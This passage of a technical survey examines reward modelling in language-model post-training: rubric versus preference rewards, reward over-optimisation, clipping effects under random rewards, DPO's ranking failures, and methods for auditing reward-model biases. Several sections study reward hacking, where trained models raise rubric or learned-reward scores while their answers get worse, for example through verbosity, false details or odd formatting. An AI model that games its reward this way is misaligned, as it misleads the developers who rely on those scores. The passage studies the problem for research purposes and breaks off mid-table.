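CAPE avoids these effects because it trains on finished text and uses no policy gradient, a choice separate from using rules. A developer could avoid the same formulas without rules by fine-tuning a model on the answers people preferred. Conversely, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined written criteria with programs that check exact constraints, trained with GSPO, and still had to switch off the division by the standard deviation.

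Supervised training can also favour some prompts over others. CAPE discards an answer when its correction fails, which happens in about 5% of rewrites by a language model. If these failures are more common on difficult prompts, those prompts get less weight, although Ball says the method has no difficulty weighting.

### Rubrics and reward models on the same prompts

Independent work on this idea mostly uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets.

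*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches fairly directly. The researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, chose the better one by several methods, and trained with DPO on each method's choices. Two methods used reward models trained on preferences, Skywork and ArmoRM. Another used a 72-billion-parameter judge model with a checklist written for each prompt, plus programs to check exact requirements. Among the benchmarks, FollowBench and InFoBench check whether answers meet stated requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole answers.

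| Source of the winner | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

(The last two columns use the versions that control for style or length.) Checklists did best at meeting requirements, and Skywork did best when the test compared whole answers. The judge's size doesn't explain the checklist's gains, because the same judge did worse without one. On safety, checklist scores identified the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. In early runs, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer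 be relevant and suit the context.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards while keeping the starting model and training data fixed. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with a rubric applied to one answer at a time, and 71.3 with a rubric that compared two answers. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, training with the conventional reward model gave a score one point higher.

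This rubric still relied on human preferences, because Jia and colleagues tuned the guidelines behind it on about 2,000 comparisons labelled by people. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 90.7% with the tuned guidelines, compared with 85.4% with the originals. The best version also wrote its criteria after seeing both answers, and accuracy fell to 86.2% when it wrote them from the prompt alone. Training on such comparisons is still preference learning, even when the judge works from written criteria.

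Other results also suggest that general rules written in advance are often a poor guide. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with a fixed list of generic criteria produced a worse model than training with criteria written for each prompt. Prompt-specific criteria also made judges of every size more accurate on pairs of medical answers. But *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that adding automatically generated criteria often made judges less accurate on general tests, partly because the model that wrote the criteria hadn't seen the answers.

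### Higher scores and worse answers

Checking answers accurately against a rubric does not ensure that they are good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GRPO. The model that checked answers against the rubrics agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

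Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are at fault because 90.2% of their weight rewards including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. If 30 criteria have equal weight, an answer that fails to send a patient to hospital loses one-thirtieth of the reward, and can make up the loss by including a reminder to drink fluids. In the paper's experiment, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer is right for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the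 physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers then varied one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| GRPO, criteria added up | 26.0 |
| GRPO, criteria added up, half the length limit | 27.1 |
| GRPO, same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 |
| GRPO, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Supervised training on example answers | 66.3 |

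Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so adding them up caused some of the loss but probably not all of it. A single overall score worked about as well as the researchers' more elaborate grouping, which reached 36.8. Training on the example answers, which came from the same project as the medical rubrics, raised the score. This supports Ball's choice of supervised training more than the choice of rules, although the result also depends on who wrote the answers. A language model, not a physician, applied the criteria in every case.

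These medical experiments show that a model can satisfy more of the written requirements while its answers get worse. Neither experiment trained a preference reward model on the same prompts, so they didn't test whether preferences would have done better.

### What remains for preferences

Ball leaves humour, beauty and creative insight to preference learning, along with situations too complex for written criteria and new fields where nobody yet knows the requirements. Ball considers these a small share of failures in practice, classing 89% of the production problems in the paper's case studies as objectively checkable. But adding preference training (DPO) after rule-based training (CAPE) raised the model's win rate in preference comparisons from 56.1% to 63.7%, while violations rose only from 2.5% to 2.9%.

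Ball may draw the line between rules and taste in the wrong place. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can rebuild an overall aesthetic judgement from separate criteria. Yet *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that rubric training improved appropriateness in only one of four fields, writing. Two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where correct conduct should be easier to specify. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing, but suggest that the model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

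## Does the bias remain when labels contain no error?

If better labels could remove every bias, developers would have little reason to replace preferences with rules. Nobody can get error-free labels from people, so researchers have separated the algorithm's effects from label error by replacing human raters with a model, removing a suspected bias from the data, or training on a reward that carries no information. Some error remains in most of these experiments, although part of it shrinks with more data.

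### A model in place of the raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so no label was wrong by the gold model's standard. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one.

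At first the learned reward and the true reward rose together. With more optimisation, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, which is called reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two curves to the gain in true reward:

$$\text{best-of-N: } R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

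The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Under best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Two kinds of error in the reward model explain the gap, and the simpler kind is random. Suppose each learned score is the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero. Picking the answer with the highest score then selects partly for positive noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the learned reward is, on average, a gain in true reward. Each score is unbiased before selection, but the scores of the chosen answers are too high on average,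 so random error in the reward model becomes systematic once a policy optimises against it.

This random error makes the policy worse than expected, but it never makes the true reward fall. The true reward falls only if errors grow as the policy's answers move away from those the labels covered. For example, suppose the answers in the comparisons run from 50 to 200 words, and longer ones are better within that range. The reward model learns from correct labels that longer is better. Past 400 words, padding makes answers worse, but no label covers that case, so the policy keeps adding words. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to account for most of the decline.

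Larger reward models reduced the decline. More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also warn that their reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case over-optimisation against real human preferences could be worse.

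### Clean labels and flipped labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with and without label noise to find out how much the noise adds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. For the noisy version, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

The researchers found over-optimisation hard to observe without randomly flipped labels, even when best-of-N chose among 12,500 answers. The flips turn a certain preference into a 75 to 25 split, which shrinks the reward gap but doesn't reverse it. They would therefore leave the ranking intact with unlimited data, so the damage came from having a limited number of labels.

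Clean labels did not remove the reward models' errors. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Compared with the average single model, combining the five scores raised the true reward under best-of-N by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In the clean-label case, all five models were trained on the same correct labels, so the labels can't be the reason they disagreed. Even with clean labels, the variance among the five scores nearly tripled during PPO training on their average, as the policy moved towards answers on which the models disagreed.

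A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of these failures. Among the five models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest held-out loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

### A larger replication

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the gold-model experiment with current models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any amount of optimisation. This separates the limit set by the data from the harm of optimising too far.

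The peak rose with the number of comparisons, but very slowly. Their theory gives this limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the labels give no information about any others. A policy can at best find the highest-reward answer among those $2pM$. If rewards follow a bell curve, the highest of $n$ rewards is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million.

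For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't establish the exact formula, but it rules out growth in proportion to $M$, which accounted for only 57%. The pattern was the same when the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

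The agreement with the theory is a little surprising. In the theory, a label for one answer gives no information about the quality of another, so taken literally it would predict no gain on the test, which used new prompts whose answers never appeared in the comparisons. The reward models learned something general, which the theory represents only through $p$. The slow growth is therefore better supported as an observation than as a law. It also comes from best-of-N selection and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, not from training a policy.

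Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Correcting the objective for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. But the models were trained on ordinary datasets with imperfect labels, so the result can't show how much over-optimisation would remain if the labels had no errors.

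### Balancing the data for length

Another approach keeps real preference data but removes the pattern from which a model might have learned the bias. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this for length. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. If the longer answer won more often in any group, they discarded pairs it had won until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

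The correlations in this table are between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly.

| Dataset and source of labels | Longer answer wins in the original data | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
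| WebGPT, human judgements | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack, votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD, answers written to be better or worse | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

The results on Stack most clearly support the view that the bias comes from the labels. The correlation disappeared, but the reward model still predicted preferences well above chance. PPO training with the balanced reward produced answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and a simulated judge preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time.

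The WebGPT result looks similar but is weaker evidence. The balanced reward model was only 52.6% accurate, so it had learned almost nothing and would not be expected to favour length. Balancing also discards data, in this case at least 11% of the pairs.

On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between reward and length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models learn mostly from a small set of easy examples. Across the three datasets, the reward models made few confident predictions, and these tended to favour the longer answer even when it was the wrong choice. Balancing equalises how often longer answers are preferred, but not how easy each comparison is to learn from. A more innocent possibility is that longer answers to a prompt contain more useful material, in which case a model that rewards usefulness would correlate with length without rewarding length itself.

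A more telling test in the same paper kept the original comparisons and added new ones, in which an answer written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt. The reward models' correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD, while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. So the models had not needed a third to a half of that correlation to predict the original labels.

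### Training on random rewards

A random reward is the extreme case, because it uses no labels that could contain errors. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that introduced GRPO) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, replacing the correct-answer check with much worse signals. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

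| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | +29.1 |
| it matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| it matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | +21.4 |
| it puts a final answer in a box | +13.8 |

The coin-flip reward should have had no effect on average under exact gradient steps. The flip is unrelated to the answer, so every answer's advantage averages zero, and it still averages zero after dividing by answer length or by the group's standard deviation. The consistent shift in the policy therefore had to come from elsewhere in the algorithm.

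Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their first version, from June 2025, but in the February 2026 revision they attribute the effect to clipping. At the usual setting, training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. For a token that starts at 2%, the limits are 2.4% and 1.6%, and both can take effect. For a token that starts at 90%, they are 108% and 72%. No probability can reach 108%, so clipping limits a very common token's losses but never its gains. Random rewards therefore push the policy towards whatever it already does most often.

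The limits can apply only when training makes several updates from each batch of answers, because every probability is still at its starting value during the first update. When the limits do apply, they introduce a bias relative to the exact gradient, and better labels could not remove this bias.

### How much of the gain is clipping?

The 21-point gain depends on what the model already tends to do, so it doesn't measure the size of that bias. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Random and other spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this tendency, mostly gained nothing from such rewards, and some got worse.

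The shift to code explains only part of the improvement. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share that used code from 65% to 90% would have added 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The remaining 10 points or so must come from greater accuracy in one or both kinds of answer.

One possible explanation is that the model had memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests random and inverted rewards and attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data included test questions. Shao and colleagues' results also suggest this. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, the spurious and weaker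 rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a general improvement in reasoning should have carried over better to the 2025 problems.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for shortcuts to memorised answers. Its method counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes much of what the paper sets out to show, since a model that had truly learned something would also get questions right that it used to miss.

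Chen et al. (2026), however, argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help without contamination. They find that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, as the account above predicts, but that reducing variety is not enough to improve accuracy. They also note that none of their training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That list may be incomplete, and contamination of the test questions is a more serious worry.

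The starting score may be too low as well. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines behind several such results and argue that reinforcement learning should beat what good prompting achieves without training. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this model is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raises its initial score considerably. Some of the apparent learning may therefore just make up for a poor prompt.

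These objections don't change how clipping works, and it applies to preference training too. When the sampled answers are equally good, differences in their learned scores are mostly noise, and GRPO's rescaling turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The policy should then drift towards the answers it already tends to give, whatever the raters wanted. The random-reward experiments all use mathematics, so they don't measure how strong that drift is in ordinary RLHF.

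### Falling short of the labels' own target

Researchers can also use real labels as a benchmark by calculating what perfect training on them would produce and comparing the actual model with that result. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) does this with ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

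Their ideal is the best policy for the standard objective, whose odds are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. It already allows for disagreement and for the pull of the reference model, so any remaining shortfall must have another cause. These are the results for four public models, with the median ideal over a range of values of β:

| Model | Achieved | Ideal | Achieved, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
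|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 points, but they overstate the algorithm's failure. Preferred answers are often longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's probability, which is why the unadjusted figures fall below 50%. The ideal figure also assumes perfect training on the test comparisons, whereas these models learned mostly from other data. The ideal figure is probably too high as well, because agreement among a few raters is treated as near-unanimity. With β = 0.1, a 99% majority is enough to reverse the ranking of a reference model that gives the other answer a billion times the probability.

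Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO and tracked how the models ranked the training pairs. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because training widened the margin between responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

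The reason lies in the starting point. Let $c$ be the logarithm of the odds by which the reference model favours the rejected answer. DPO ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With $β = 0.1$, the loss has to fall to 0.31 when $c = 10$ and below 0.007 when $c = 50$, which is common when answers differ in length by dozens of tokens. The model starts to overfit long before most pairs with $c = 50$ reach that loss.

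Some of those pairs should keep their current ranking. At β = 0.1 and $c = 10$, even perfect training would reverse the ranking only if more than 73% of people preferred the other answer. In these experiments, ranking accuracy and the model's win rate rose together early on, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, so higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better writing. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their result shows that DPO often stops well short of its own objective, but doesn't establish a limit on how good the answers can be.

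### Why a small reward error can ruin a policy

Coste and colleagues' reward models showed that a lower held-out loss does not always mean a better policy. More generally, optimising against a reward model can produce a bad policy, however small the model's average error, if the error falls in the wrong place. Lamparth and colleagues list Fluri and colleagues (2025) among several earlier studies of this mismatch. An example with two answers is enough to show it.

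Suppose the reference model writes an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and a harmful one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0 and −1. The reward model scores the ordinary answer correctly but gives the harmful one +1. Its error on the harmful answer is 2, so its average error over the reference model's output is only 0.002. At β = 0.1, the policy that is optimal under the reward model multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and writes it 96% of the time. The average true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96.

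Correct labels would not reliably prevent this. In 1,000 comparisons between answers from the reference model, the harmful answer would appear about twice, with a 14% chance of not appearing. If it did not appear, its score would depend entirely on how the reward model generalised from other answers.

A guarantee does exist, but it is weak. If the learned rewards span a range $S$ from lowest to highest, no answer can become more than $e^{S/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. The average error over the trained policy's answers is therefore at most

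$$e^{S/\beta}\times(\text{average error over the reference model's answers})$$

With $S = 1$, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. A small enough error ensures a good policy, but the largest error that still does so shrinks exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. In the example, raising β to 1 would keep the probability of the harmful answer below 0.3%.

Simplifying the reward does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. They show that leaving out some terms, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually does not make a reward unhackable.

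The same sensitivity makes human mistakes more harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which the reward partly treats a means to a goal as valuable in itself. There, even slightly confusing the means with the goal leads to a policy that performs badly on the true reward.

### Which errors shrink

With error-free labels, the remaining errors respond very differently to more resources:

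| Source of error | More comparisons | Larger reward model | More sampled answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation of a learned reward | shrinks slowly | shrinks | eventually grows under best-of-N |
| Leanings inherited from the starting model | usually shrink | no sign of shrinking | no effect |
| Ranking by Borda count when people disagree | no effect | no effect | no effect |
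| Pull towards the reference model under a perfect reward | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Division of the loss by answer length | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| GRPO's baseline error in groups with mixed results | no effect | no effect | shrinks |

The effect of clipping depends mainly on how many updates the program makes from each batch, so it does not fit neatly into the table. With more comparisons, DPO might correct more rankings because it would overfit later, but Chen and colleagues tested only one dataset.

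The errors that shrink with more data do so at very different rates. Collecting a few times as many answers per prompt is feasible, but doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ would mean going from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. The over-optimisation error may therefore be permanent in practice, even though enough data could remove it. The errors that don't shrink are in some ways easier to deal with, because they come from a known term in a formula or a known rule for combining preferences, and developers can change either without collecting new labels.

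## Can the bias be measured?

Developers can calculate some biases from a formula, such as the effect of dividing a loss by answer length. A learned reward has no readable formula, so researchers have to test how it scores answers. They have found real biases this way, but mostly on fixed sets of answers, and a trained policy may write very different answers.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

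The most direct test is the paired comparison behind the earlier results on bold text and stated confidence. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a reward model's bias towards a feature $A$ as the average difference in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

The paper calls a feature a bias if $R(A)$ is positive but a judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheap substitute for human judges.

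One of their tests used questions about plausible events that never happened. Adding specific false details to an answer raised its score from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, by an average of 2.52 (± 0.51). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.52 implies that 93% of people would choose the version with false details. The judge preferred that version only 16% of the time.

The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, so the test comes close to isolating a cause. The mean reward gap for sycophancy does not, because answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user can also differ in tone. However, the test relies on a language model to make the edits, and the model may change more than it should. Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three companies so that the result would not depend on how one model edits.

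The result also depends on the prompts. On 512 varied prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, a bias hidden in the average over the varied prompts.

Known biases are still common in good reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found that the reward models favored the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of answers.

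### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Someone has to name a feature before a paired test can measure it. Wang and colleagues automated that step by showing a language model sampled answers with their rewards and asking which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. Their prompt didn't mention reward-model biases, so that the model would not just list well-known ones. Their program tested each suggestion on rewritten pairs, kept those that best combined a high reward with a low rating from the judge, and asked the model for variations, repeating this for five rounds.

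The strangest discovery grew out of a typing error in one sampled answer to a political question:

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

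A researcher would be unlikely to test triple spaces on a hunch. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

The other topics may still contain biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the language model was most likely to suggest the right feature if a sizable share of the sampled answers had it and a sizable share didn't. The language model can't suggest a feature that appears in no sample, although later variations may reach such a feature. Whether some of the candidates count as biases also depends on the judge's taste. One candidate was advising a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which some people would consider good advice.

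*RewardExplainer* (2026) relies less on a judge. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with a human preference and the feature passes a paired test in both directions. However, it starts from 50 pairs of answers per reward model, so a bias that affects 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of them.

A bias in the reward model may never reach the policy. For example, none of the sampled answers contained triple spaces. Suppose the reference model writes them in one answer in a million. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 60, so the trained policy would write them in only 60 answers in a million. Another candidate bias, telling believers in a conspiracy theory that their vigilance shows responsible scepticism, appeared in 33% of sampled answers. The same gap would raise that to 97%. Ranking biases by reward gap alone would make the two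 seem equally serious.

### Regressing reward on features

Regression works on ordinary answers, with no rewriting. It finds the weighted sum of features that best predicts the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call these weights the reward's linear reliance on the features:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

Here Φ is the list of measured features, such as length and stated confidence. Each weight in $g$ gives the effect of one feature with the others held fixed.

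The measured bias depends heavily on which features are on the list. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of confidence and nothing for length, but length and confidence have a correlation of 0.5 in the test answers. (Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.) A regression on length alone gives length a spurious weight of 0.5. A regression on both features gives the correct weights, 0 for length and 1 for confidence.

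Pooling answers to different prompts can also hide bias among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers in one benchmark, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects the policy.

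### What a benchmark score covers

Reward-model benchmarks measure how often a model ranks answers correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Skywork-V2-8B had the highest average in the paper, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising on-topic answers and 66.3% on judging whether answers followed precise instructions. The same model also gives higher scores to answers with triple spaces. A benchmark counts a model's errors on the benchmark's own answers, but rarely shows which feature caused those errors.

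One area, called Ties, does test for a specific fault, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives red 5 points, green 3 and brown 2. Both right answers score above the wrong one, but the model loses marks because the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown. Training on such a reward would push the policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

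A reward model can also score well on the benchmark for the wrong reasons. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark's labels for superficial patterns. In the safety area, an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being the correct answer. Refusing is often right there, so the labels are not necessarily wrong, but a reward model that simply scored apologies higher would do well. In Ties, the odds ratio for length was 2. The search found no such pattern among the 95 candidates it tried for precise instructions, though it could have missed a more complicated one.

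### Reliance changes with the answers

All these tests use what Lamparth and colleagues call an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers on which researchers examine the reward model. The answers that a policy produces after training on the reward form the policy-induced distribution. Reliance depends on both the reward model and the answers, so it can be zero on the audit distribution and large on the policy's answers.

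With one feature, the formula for reliance reduces to $\mathbb{E}[\phi r]/\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]$. Let φ be an answer's length, measured in hundreds of words above or below the audit average, and suppose the reward model gives each answer a score of φ².

| Answers | Values of φ | Rewards | Reliance on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | (−1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 0 |
| Trained policy | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 9 | (1 + 8 + 27)/14 ≈ 2.6 |

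In the audit, the effect of length on reward among short answers cancels out the effect among long ones. But the trained policy writes only long answers, and among those the reward rises steeply with length.

The choice of audit answers can reverse the direction of a correction. In a worked case with a similar squared term, Lamparth and colleagues estimated the reliance on length and subtracted its contribution from the reward. When the audit answers were of average length, the estimate was 1.0 and the correction lowered the true reward by 0.10. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimate was −1.4, so the subtraction added a reward for length and raised the true reward by 0.14.

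### One audit result, four outcomes

A correction of this kind always passes its own audit, because it subtracts exactly the reliance that the audit measured. The effect on the policy is another matter. Let π be the policy trained on the original reward and π′ the policy trained on the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by two changes:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_{\text{true}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{true}}]$$

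$\Delta J$ is the change in true reward, and $\Delta_j$ is the change in another spurious feature, meaning one that has no effect on the true reward when the other features are held constant. A real fix raises the true reward without moving the other spurious features. If the true reward rises but another spurious feature moves, the success is contaminated. If another spurious feature moves and the true reward doesn't rise, the bias has relocated. An overcorrection lowers the true reward without moving the other spurious features.

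Their insufficiency theorem concerns every score $B$ that researchers could compute from the audit distribution $\mu_{\text{aud}}$, including accuracy, calibration and reliance. Write $r$ for the original reward and $r'$ for the corrected one. For any β > 0, there are four reference models for which

$$B\big[(r,\, r',\, r_{\text{true}},\, \Phi)\ \text{under}\ \mu_{\text{aud}}\big]$$

has the same value, while the four outcomes are a real fix, a contaminated success, a relocated bias and an overcorrection. The true reward is among the inputs, so even perfect knowledge of which audit answers are better would not help.

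An example adapted from their proof shows why. Answers have three features (length, confidence and accuracy), each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is accuracy alone. The reward model adds up all three features, and the correction removes length. For a reward with weights $c$ and a reference model whose features have covariance matrix Σ, the best policy is proportional to

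$$\exp\big(-\tfrac12\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi + c^\top\phi/\beta\big)$$

This is a bell curve with mean $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length changes its weight from 1 to 0, so average confidence changes by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average accuracy by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the correlation of length with confidence and $\Sigma_{13}$ its correlation with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all four reference models. At β = 1:

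| Reference model | Length with confidence | Length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
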